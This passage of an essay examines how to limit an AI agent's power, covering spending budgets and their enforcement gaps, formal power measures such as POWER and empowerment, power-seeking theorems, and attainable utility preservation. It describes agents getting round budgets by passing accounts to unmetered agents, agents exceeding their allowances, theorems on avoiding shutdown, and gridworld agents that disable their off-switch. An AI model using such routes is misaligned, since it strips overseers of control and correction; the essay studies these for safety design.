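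To meet that proviso, Khan's standard estimator reserves four to six times what the calls cost, so it can refuse calls that the budget could have paid for. The guarantee also does not hold for models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length does not cover. Orders are easier to budget for, because an order form states the amount before anyone sends it.

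### The conditions for bounding impact

Keeping the meter below its cap is not the same as keeping the agent's impact below some level. Let $e(a)$ be the effect of an action $a$ and $k(a)$ its charge. A use-charged budget does bound total impact if four conditions hold:

- The software checks each action beforehand and blocks any that would take the total charge above $B$.
- Every action that has an effect passes through the meter.
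- Charges scale with effects, so that for some constant $\lambda$, no action has an effect greater than $\lambda$ times its charge.
- The allowance never refills.

Then

$$\sum e(a) \;\le\; \lambda \sum k(a) \;\le\; \lambda B .$$

The bound does not depend on the agent's holdings. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ and $B = 3$, so the agent makes at most three units of change however much it has saved. A deployer who can meet all four conditions may count use alone without committing Morriss's exercise fallacy, because the cap restricts what the agent is able to do next and does not assume that an unused account gives no power.

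In practice the conditions often fail, and then the number of accounts starts to matter.

Checking a budget before each action isn't enough if the check doesn't reserve any money, because several actions can pass the same check together. Khan gave three agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked the balance, made a call costing 23 units and then recorded the charge. In all 30 trials, all three agents checked before any had recorded a charge, so they all went ahead and spent 69 units in total. When Khan made each agent reserve its share at the moment of checking, only one could proceed and spending stayed within the budget.

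*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents under controls, draws the same distinction between a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, and a reservation, which does. It also notes that discovering an accounting failure after an outside effect does not undo the effect.

If nine orders were sent at the same moment on day ten, each could pass its check because the total would still be zero. Nine units of change would follow, even though the software had checked every order in advance. An agent with three accounts would gain nothing from the same flaw, because it can send only three orders. An agent's stored power therefore determines how much change one lapse in enforcement can allow.

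A budget can be exceeded when software doesn't count all the spending against it. Docker's cost limit counts nothing for a model that has no listed price, although the software displays a warning. Microsoft's engineers found that two agents sharing a $2 budget could spend $4, even though every test had passed, because each agent ran as a separate process with its own counter starting at zero. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. With a budget of 10 and nothing spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, together exceeding the limit.

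An agent can put more of its stored power to use than its own budget allows by giving some of it to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps three of its nine accounts and gives three to each of two other agents, and each of the three agents has its own budget of three units. Together they can place nine orders without exceeding any budget. If the purchasing agent had opened only three accounts, they could have placed only three orders in total, however it shared the accounts.

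*Global Coherence* offers two fixes. A central ledger can check the combined total, or the deployer can split the budget into fixed shares, but then no agent can use what another leaves unused. Docker uses the first method, so agents that name the same budget share it. Ye and Tan require that total consumption across all agents stay within the overall budget $B$. They report no violations in 50 trials, but that result seems to concern the allowances the system assigned, since the agent that used 56,000 tokens on an allowance of 40,000 was in one of those trials.

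Either repair works only for agents inside the scheme. If the purchasing agent passes its accounts to an agent that nobody meters, a ledger of the metered agents' orders will be accurate but will omit every order the unmetered agent places through those accounts.

The amount a budget charges for an action may not match the action's effects. Call counts are easy to enforce, and people often use them as a stand-in for something else. Khan found that using step limits to control spending produced overshoots of up to 1,395% of the dollar cap. Dollars can be just as poor a stand-in for impact, since an email that costs a fraction of a cent to write can cancel a shipment worth thousands of dollars.

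Suppose the purchasing budget charged one unit for each *round* of orders instead of one for each account used. A round through nine accounts would then use one unit of the budget and make nine units of change, leaving two units in the budget. In the bound above, $\lambda$ would be the number of accounts, so the agent could raise the bound by opening more accounts. The charge in *The Irreversibility Budget* avoids this particular problem because it increases with the loss that would remain after recovery.

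According to Docker's documentation, the budget ceiling in its software applies to each session, not to an agent's lifetime, so a new session starts with a fresh budget. Over $p$ periods, a budget of $B$ per period allows a total charge of $pB$. Such a budget limits the rate of change but not the total amount, which may be exactly what the deployer wants.

Accounts that stay open after the budget refills make the rate harder to control. Suppose the example continues past day ten. On each later day the agent can either open an account or place a round of orders, and the budget returns to three on day eleven. An agent that kept its accounts can make three units of change on day ten and three more on day eleven. If its accounts had closed when the period ended, it would have to spend days eleven, twelve and thirteen opening new ones, and it could not make three units of change in a single day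 again until day fourteen.

A larger allowance also lets an agent use idle accounts. Ye and Tan return the unspent part of a finished agent's budget to a common pool, from which other agents can draw. If the purchasing agent draws three extra units from such a pool before day ten, it can order through six accounts in one round. An agent with only three accounts could not use the extra units that day. Raising the limit so that a stalled task can finish has the same effect. The operator may think of this as adding three units of spending, but the agent already had the accounts it needed to spend them.

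The bound also assumes that the limit itself stays put, and an agent's stored power might serve to change it.

### Effects without any use

Unused power can also have effects while the agent does nothing and all four conditions hold. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the general pattern in the 1930s as the "rule of anticipated reactions", and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government*. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates it with a President who sends Congress only the bills that most members will accept. Congress passes all of them, so a tally of votes makes the President look dominant.

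Bachrach and Baratz use the case to warn against crediting the President with power over Congress. The case also shows that Congress's power to reject bills shaped every bill it received, even though it rejected none.

The suppliers who shipped goods before the purchasing agent asked for them gave it what it wanted, but people can also react in ways the agent neither wants nor knows about. Suppose its nine accounts are with nine flour merchants, and each merchant holds back a sack in case the agent orders. A bakery that would have bought those sacks goes short, even though the agent has ordered nothing and its budget still shows three units.

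A perfectly enforced cap of three orders might not change this, even if every merchant knows about it. No merchant can tell whether it will receive one of the three orders, and each may decide that losing the agent's business would cost more than an unsold sack. Nine sacks would then stay in storage. The size of the effect depends on the number of accounts, not the number of orders the budget permits. If the merchants could coordinate, they might agree to hold back only three sacks in total.

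Bachrach and Baratz would probably call this influence, since they reserve "power" for cases in which one party complies for fear of a penalty that another threatens, but the bakery goes short whatever it is called. One of their conditions for a successful threat still applies here, that the other party must believe the threat is not idle. The merchants act on what they believe about the agent, so a secret cap would not release the nine sacks, while a public ban on all orders would if the merchants believed it. Announcing a limit made no difference to the agents that Nabi and colleagues tested, but it could make a good deal of difference to the people who deal with an agent.

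Charging the agent for such effects would be hard. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a sentry who levels his gun and orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops, but he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry, so the gun made no difference. A merchant might likewise keep a spare sack every week for other reasons. To attribute the nine sacks to the agent's accounts, someone would have to work out what the merchants would have done if the agent had held no accounts.

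## Formal definitions of power as capacity

The flour merchants held back sacks because of what the purchasing agent could do with its nine accounts. A deployer who wants to limit or penalize that capacity needs a numerical measure of it, and neither the order count nor the list of accounts is one. AI researchers have proposed several such measures. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on POWER, which Turner and colleagues defined.

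They start from what they call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, citing Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* (2019). Morriss's account is also dispositional, since he holds that whisky can intoxicate even while it is sealed in a bottle. Turning the view into a formula requires specifying what counts as achieving a goal and which goals belong in the range.

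### From one goal to many

For a single goal, Turner and colleagues use optimal value, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ to make the discount rate $\gamma$ explicit. They attach rewards to states, so the agent receives $R(s)$ for each step it spends in state $s$.

Because the deployer may not know the goal, the next step is to average over goals. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. The average optimal value of a state is

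$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

The formula averages over goals only after the agent has picked the best policy for each one, so it describes an agent that knows its goal and an observer who doesn't.

As a measure of power, this average has two faults. It includes $R(s)$, the reward for where the agent already is, which the agent can no longer affect. Turner and colleagues subtract it. The average also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and to 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Without the present step, the total is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing by that amount turns it back into a reward per step. With both corrections, the definition is

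$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

POWER is roughly the reward per step that the agent could obtain from the next step onwards, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

### POWER on day ten

On the morning of day ten, the purchasing agent can no longer open accounts. With $k$ accounts, it can order through any subset of them, so there are $2^k$ possible endings, each with a different set of suppliers shipping. (The state must now record which suppliers ship, unlike the simpler state in the first section.) We assume that the world stays in whichever ending the agent picks, and that each ending's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. We ignore the budget for now.

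Let $M$ be the highest reward among the available endings. The agent collects $R(s)$ now and $M$ at every later step, so $V^*_R = R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}M$. Subtracting $R(s)$ and multiplying by $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$ leaves only $M$, so POWER is the expected value of $M$, whatever the discount rate.

The chance that $n$ uniform draws all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the expected highest draw is

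$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{and with } n = 2^k, \qquad \text{POWER} = \frac{2^k}{2^k+1}.$$

| Open accounts | Possible endings | POWER | Units charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.889 | 0 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.998 | 0 |

POWER rises with each added account while the use meter stays at zero, so it measures unused capacity that the budget does not count. The gains shrink quickly, however. Going from three accounts to nine triples the number of orders the agent can place but raises POWER by only 0.11.

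An enforced budget also has little effect on POWER. If the software blocks every order after the third, an agent with nine accounts can still choose among $1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130$ endings, and its POWER is $130/131$, or 0.992. The cap reduces the most the agent can change from nine units to three, but it reduces POWER by less than 0.006. The drop is small because POWER measures how well the agent could do by its own goals rather than how much it could change, and with 130 endings to choose from, an agent with a random goal can nearly always find one it likes very much.

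The figures also depend on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only being shut down gives the shutdown state the greatest POWER.

### Accounts the agent could still open

At the start of day one the agent has no accounts, but it could open one every day and have nine by day ten. A patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, loses almost nothing by preparing for nine days, so its POWER on day one is already close to 0.998. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is at least 0.95.

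The figures below give the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, for an agent that opens an account every day and for one that idles.

| Morning of | Accounts if it opens daily | POWER | Accounts if it idles | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Day 4 | 3 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.985 |
| Day 7 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.889 |
| Day 9 | 8 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Day 10 | 9 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.500 |

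Opening accounts never raises the patient agent's POWER. It only stops POWER from falling. A ceiling of 0.9 would rule this agent out before it had done anything, while a ban on increases would never stop it from opening an account. Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their definition of power-seeking, because they make it relative: one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By that definition, opening an account seeks more POWER than idling on each of the nine days. (The choice of comparison also matters for attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals.)

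Turner and colleagues prove more generally (Proposition 5.5) that if each of two states can reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. The bound holds because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose only one step.

Suppose there were no day ten, and the agent could open or close one account at each step indefinitely. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards between 0 and 1, each extra account could then change POWER by at most 0.01, so an agent with nine accounts and an agent with none would differ in POWER by at most 0.09.

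POWER counts what the agent could acquire along with what it holds. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy the agent at all, since an employee who can get the vault keys by asking is nearly as dangerous as one who already has them. But it is a serious drawback for tracking how an agent builds up power during a deployment, because most of the POWER value is already there at the start.

But the proposition requires certainty, which a deployer can remove. If an operator randomly refuses half of all requests for accounts, the patient agent's POWER on day one falls from 0.998 to 0.936. Each approval then raises the agent's POWER and each refusal lowers it, so the measure begins to track what the agent obtains.

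### Ability or ableness

Whether POWER measures what Morriss calls ability or what he calls ableness depends partly on how the modeller defines the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. If the function describes the deployment as it stands, including the enforced budget, POWER is 0.992 on day ten and measures ableness. If it leaves out the budget, POWER is 0.998 and measures an ability the agent would have if enforcement failed. A deployer could calculate both values with the same formula.

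The accounts that the agent might open later fit this reading too. The agent isn't able to order anything on day one, but in its actual circumstances it is able to bring about any of 512 endings by day ten, which is ableness over ten days.

POWER is always closer to ability with respect to the agent's own competence, because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. There is a policy on which you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows.

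In their illustration, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but two of these can each be reached only by a single action in an astronomically long list. If rewards are uniform, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one with complete knowledge would score 5/6.

A purchasing agent that holds nine accounts but has worked out only two suppliers' order forms would similarly score 4/5. It could gain power by reading the other seven forms, without opening another account or spending any of its budget. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell how much an agent has worked out. Ordinary POWER at least errs toward overestimating the agent's power, since no agent can do better than the best policy.

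### Empowerment and the one-bit switch

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't involve goals at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe their *empowerment* as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that follow. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, so the measure treats the world as a telephone line along which the agent sends messages to its own future. For actions $A$ over the next $n$ steps and the state $S'$ at the end of them,

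$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S').$$

Here $I(A;S')$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that seeing the later state would reveal about the agent's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On day ten, nine accounts give $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, and $k$ accounts give $k$ bits. Empowerment therefore keeps rising as accounts are added, unlike POWER, which flattens out. It is also more sensitive than POWER to an enforced budget, which reduces it from nine bits to about seven.

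The answer depends on the number of steps, $n$. On the morning of day nine, an agent with eight accounts can only open another or do nothing in its next step, so its one-step empowerment is one bit, the same as for an agent with no accounts. Its two-step empowerment is nine bits. Ten-step empowerment measured from day one is also nine bits, counting only which suppliers ship, so empowerment over a long horizon includes accounts the agent has not yet opened.

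Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and they give an environment in which empowerment keeps alternating between odd and even horizons and never converges. They also show that empowerment can fail to reflect the freedom to choose again. For example, one agent must pick one of two suppliers today and keep it tomorrow, while another can switch overnight. Each agent has two possible states on either day, so empowerment is one bit for both, although the agent that can switch controls four sequences of states and the other only two. Turner and colleagues allow that measuring the capacity between actions and whole sequences of states might fix this.

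Another problem with empowerment matters more for safety. Because it is measured by mutual information, it depends on how many states the agent can choose among, not on how much those states differ. Suppose an agent controls a switch that can cut off the electricity to a million homes. Its two positions lead to two later states, so the agent's empowerment is one bit. An account for ordering pencils also gives one bit, and nine such accounts give nine bits. Describing each home's supply separately would not raise the figure for the switch, because the agent could still produce only two patterns, all on or all off.

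POWER has the same trouble if rewards are independent and uniform. The switch scores 2/3, as the pencil account does. But POWER can take account of the homes through the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose each goal gives every home its own random reward for having electricity and another for lacking it, and adds them all up. On average, being free to choose the better position is then worth about 163 units of reward per step, against one sixth of a unit for a switch that serves a single home. The large switch counts for nearly a thousand times as much. (The figure isn't a million because a random goal favours light in some homes and darkness in others, and these preferences mostly cancel out.)

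Empowerment is defined without rewards, so it cannot be corrected in this way. A drawback of the correction is that whoever chooses $\mathcal{D}$ has to decide what matters. Lukes's example of a judge raises the same issue, since a judge able to impose a death sentence has more power than one able to impose only a long list of lesser sentences.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues defined POWER to study how agents behave. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, and that under certain conditions most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

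Here, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, it is true at least as often as its reverse across all the ways of reassigning that function's rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle in state A or state B, and the three final states have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and A or B gets it in the other four, so staying on is optimal in four cases out of six. The count would be the same for any three different rewards.

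Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising only its long-run average reward will tend to avoid any single final state, including shutdown. They apply this to Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If the player turns left, a ghost kills it and the game ends, whereas other directions leave thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour not turning left, though few resemble the game's own score.

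The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In another of the paper's environments, going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, north is the better move for only a third of the goals.

The proofs assume a finite, fully observable environment, an optimal policy, and enough symmetry for one set of options to contain a relabelled copy of another. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that very patient agents will gather resources at other agents' expense.

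Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to many decision procedures whose goal designers could change by adjusting a parameter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that Krakovna and Kramar extend them further, to agents that learn goals of their own.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we can learn very little about an actual agent by counting rearrangements of its goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have been swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. For the same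 reason, he thinks we can't infer that an agent trained on reasonably good data came close to having goals that favour power.

This seems right about the mathematics, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They remark that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The remaining dispute is about how reliably training works. Turner expects most possible objectives to give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. Thorstad points to the moral understanding that language models already show, and reports that one refused when he asked it to infect everybody with tumours to cure cancer quickly. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a long task.

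Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern something milder than the danger they are meant to establish. An agent has POWER if it is well placed to achieve goals, and it might want that position in order to save the whales. Wanting to permanently disempower humanity is much more extreme. This is a fair objection to an argument that predicts catastrophe, but the breadth of the definition is useful for setting limits, because an agent with the ships to save the whales could usually use them for other purposes.

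Thorstad's *Dreamland* example is a bigger problem for POWER as a measure. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad says that defenders must either accept this, which would make the danger easy to remedy, or reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide.

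An unweighted count of options makes the switch look trivial, and it has the opposite problem in Dreamland, where it makes an agent that can't affect anyone look powerful. An agent there that can move freely among 512 ways of counting sheep has POWER of 0.998 under independent uniform rewards, exactly as much as the agent with nine purchasing accounts.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would rationally choose, rather than counting states in this way. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that leave more options for later, but no bias towards acquiring resources in general.

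Those biases can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that an early action which leaves more choices open is attractive because more plans begin with it, but it also makes the future less predictable, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. The conflict doesn't arise for the purchasing agent, because its accounts always work. If suppliers often lost its orders, this result would give less reason to expect it to open all nine accounts.

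### Comparing power without a single number

Tarsney analyzes power using *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent's position gives it a set of lotteries to choose from. In the clearest case, one position confers more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other set and at least one more. This is the easy case that Lukes identified, and nine accounts against two is an example. Tarsney proves that an agent with random final goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

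Tarsney proves a stronger result for a position that extends the available lotteries in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would choose it. Real choices rarely have either structure, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, but gets weaker results.

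Tarsney's central negative result is that no complete ranking of positions can work for every kind of goal. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In the *boost* position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

| Agent's values | Expected value with a veto | Expected value with a boost |
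|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while the one that is hard to please prefers the boost. POWER with uniform rewards happens to rate the two positions equally, so it doesn't capture this difference. A deployer who fears one particular disaster has good reason to prefer an agent with the veto, because that agent can make the disaster at most one-third likely, while an agent with the boost can make it one-half likely. Tarsney's result limits how well a power ranking can predict choices. A deployer can still rank positions by the harm they permit, but must first decide which outcomes count as harm.

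The difficulty disappears as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any goal, no other position is better. But whether an agent has absolute power depends on which outcomes are counted. If they cover only which of nine suppliers ship, the agent with nine accounts and no working budget already has absolute power.

One agent's absolute power, in this sense, needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one agent's power tends to reduce another's, but neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues have worked out exactly when this happens.

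### Measuring what people can do

Heitzig and Potham measure human power, because they want AI systems to protect and increase it. They treat a goal $g$ as an event that a person might want to bring about, and estimate the probability $V(s,g)$ that the person would succeed if they wanted it. A person's power in state $s$ is then

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that uncertain success counts for less. Someone who can reliably achieve either of two goals has one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two new outcomes, can reach any of four goals with a probability of 1/2. With $\zeta = 2$ the sum is $4 \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$, which gives no power at all.

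This measure is closer to ableness than POWER is. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning, with fixed beliefs about how others behave. They also assume that people expect the worst from the AI system unless it has committed itself, which gives the system a reason to make promises. The system does not need to estimate what anybody wants.

Their formula also works for an artificial agent. If the purchasing agent plans perfectly and its accounts always work, nine accounts give nine bits, the same as empowerment. If each order has a 90% chance of arriving, the figure falls to 7.7 bits (again with $\zeta = 2$). The switch that serves a million homes still scores one bit, because the sum weights every goal equally.

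For the switch, it may be better to measure what the people it affects can do. Each household can do less without electricity, so a sum over households would include a million losses, while the agent's own score counts the switch as one bit. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is more complicated than a sum and gives extra weight to people who have little power left.

A deployer could then require that human power never fall below its starting level. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a constraint like this and warns that it might leave the agent with no permissible course of action. The paper adds that any metric of human power will almost certainly miss some aspects of it, so it recommends against maximising one completely.

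A measure of this kind can register harm even when the agent doesn't use its power. Suppose the bakery could have made either bread or cake this week, but without the reserved flour it can make only bread. The bakery's power has fallen from one bit to zero.

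## Penalties for gaining power before it is used

The purchasing agent's nine accounts left the bakery short of flour, even though the agent had ordered nothing. To prevent effects like that, a deployer has to discourage the agent from opening accounts. One way is to measure the agent's power and subtract some of it from the agent's reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests penalizing an agent for gaining the power to cause harm, even if it never uses that power, under the heading "penalize influence". Designers of an office-cleaning robot mostly worry about what it does, such as knocking over a vase in its way. But they might also want to keep it from bringing a bucket of water in among delicate electronic equipment, even if it is never going to pour any out, because having the water there makes damage much easier.

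Amodei and colleagues considered measuring an agent's influence by its empowerment, which researchers usually have agents maximise. They proposed penalising it instead, but they explained why this would not quite work. A switch that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment. Conversely, if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment because its actions leave a complete record in the world, though it may have changed nothing important.

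They also warned that the penalty could lead an agent to destroy a vase now so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later. If every lost ability improves the score, a purchasing agent could raise its own by driving its suppliers out of business. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers penalising *reductions* in empowerment instead, and finds that this would miss some side effects.

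### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency*. AUP penalizes an agent for losing abilities as well as for gaining them. "Attainable utility" is their name for optimal value, the most reward an agent could collect for a given goal.

They assume that designers will make mistakes in the reward function and correct them after watching the agent. A correction won't help if the agent has already wrecked the factory's equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has written that goal down. Turner told AXRP (2021), an interview podcast, that the agent could be basically unaware of the true human goal and still "come out on top".

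Protecting the ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will often protect the ability to pursue the right one, but only if such abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine gets in the way of making any of its products.

The designer chooses a set of *auxiliary goals*, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted optimally for that goal afterwards. The *no-op*, written $\varnothing$, is the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total difference it makes compared with the no-op:

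$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right| .$$

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. The designer therefore divides it by a scale, usually the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

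The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's view of how wrong the reward function $R$ might be.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves them with values of 10 and 6. An action that changes these to 12 and 5 has a penalty of $2 + 1 = 3$, because the gain and the loss add up instead of cancelling. Dividing the penalty by the scale of 16 and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$ gives a deduction of about 0.13 of a point.

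### Charging for gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the right goal. Suppose that operators are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it could collect very little reward for any auxiliary goal after shutdown. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it could collect much more. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, whereas AUP penalizes hiding heavily because it changes the agent's abilities so much.

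AUP also penalizes an agent for shutting itself down when nobody has asked it to, and it heavily penalizes destroying the vase, because many goals are easier to achieve with an intact vase. Similarly, it gives a purchasing agent with nine accounts no incentive to close six of them, because closing an account changes what the agent could do, just as opening one does.

### What counts as doing nothing

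A penalty on change needs a *baseline*, the situation the designer compares the agent's effects against. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but an agent penalized for every difference from that state will resist changes it didn't cause, including the movement of a clock's hands.

According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most early methods used an *inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues take to mean the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. They give the example of a robot whose job is to rescue items that someone has thrown away by mistake. After the robot rescues a vase and collects its reward, it is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. The robot may therefore throw the vase away again to end the penalty.

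AUP uses *stepwise* inaction, which compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from wherever the agent is now. The robot pays for the rescue once and has no reason to undo it. Doing nothing always costs nothing. (Doing nothing isn't always safe, however. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box shouldn't suddenly stop.)

A drawback of stepwise inaction is that it penalizes the purchasing agent for opening an account but not for keeping it unused. If an operator opens the account for the agent, there is no penalty at all, because the agent would have received the account by doing nothing.

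### Five small experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put, for at most 20 steps. The agent earns one point for completing its task. Each room also has a possible side effect that the reward function doesn't include. If the agent caused it, the researchers deducted two points from a score that the agent couldn't see.

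- In *Options*, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good. The room comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which adapted it from the puzzle game Sokoban.
- In *Damage*, a person paces across the route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In *Correction*, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.
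- In *Offset*, a conveyor belt is carrying a vase to its destruction. The agent earns its point by rescuing the vase, and should not put it back on the belt.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. They set $\gamma$ to 0.996 and $\lambda$ to 0.67. One version of AUP was *model-free*, meaning it had no model of the room and learned by trial and error. It trained for 6,000 episodes and moved at random in the first 4,000. The researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials. The other agents, except a standard learner with no penalty, had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead.

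The researchers also tested versions of AUP with one design choice changed, called ablations. For comparison, they included *relative reachability*, a method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each room.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
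| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, model-free | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Most of the failures follow from the agents' designs. The agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt, and the agent with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. The agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch, because avoiding shutdown caused no loss. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used a stepwise inaction baseline and also penalized gains, so these results support those two choices more than they support random auxiliary goals.

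AUP takes less computation than relative reachability, because it needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is a million values in a world with 1,000 states. Five random goals were enough for AUP to avoid side effects, which is good evidence that abilities are correlated, at least in rooms like these.

The model-free version disabled the off-switch at every weight $\lambda$ up to 1. Above 1, it left the switch alone but also never finished a task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can collect nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the whole scale, so finishing the task is worth $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when the weight is above 1.

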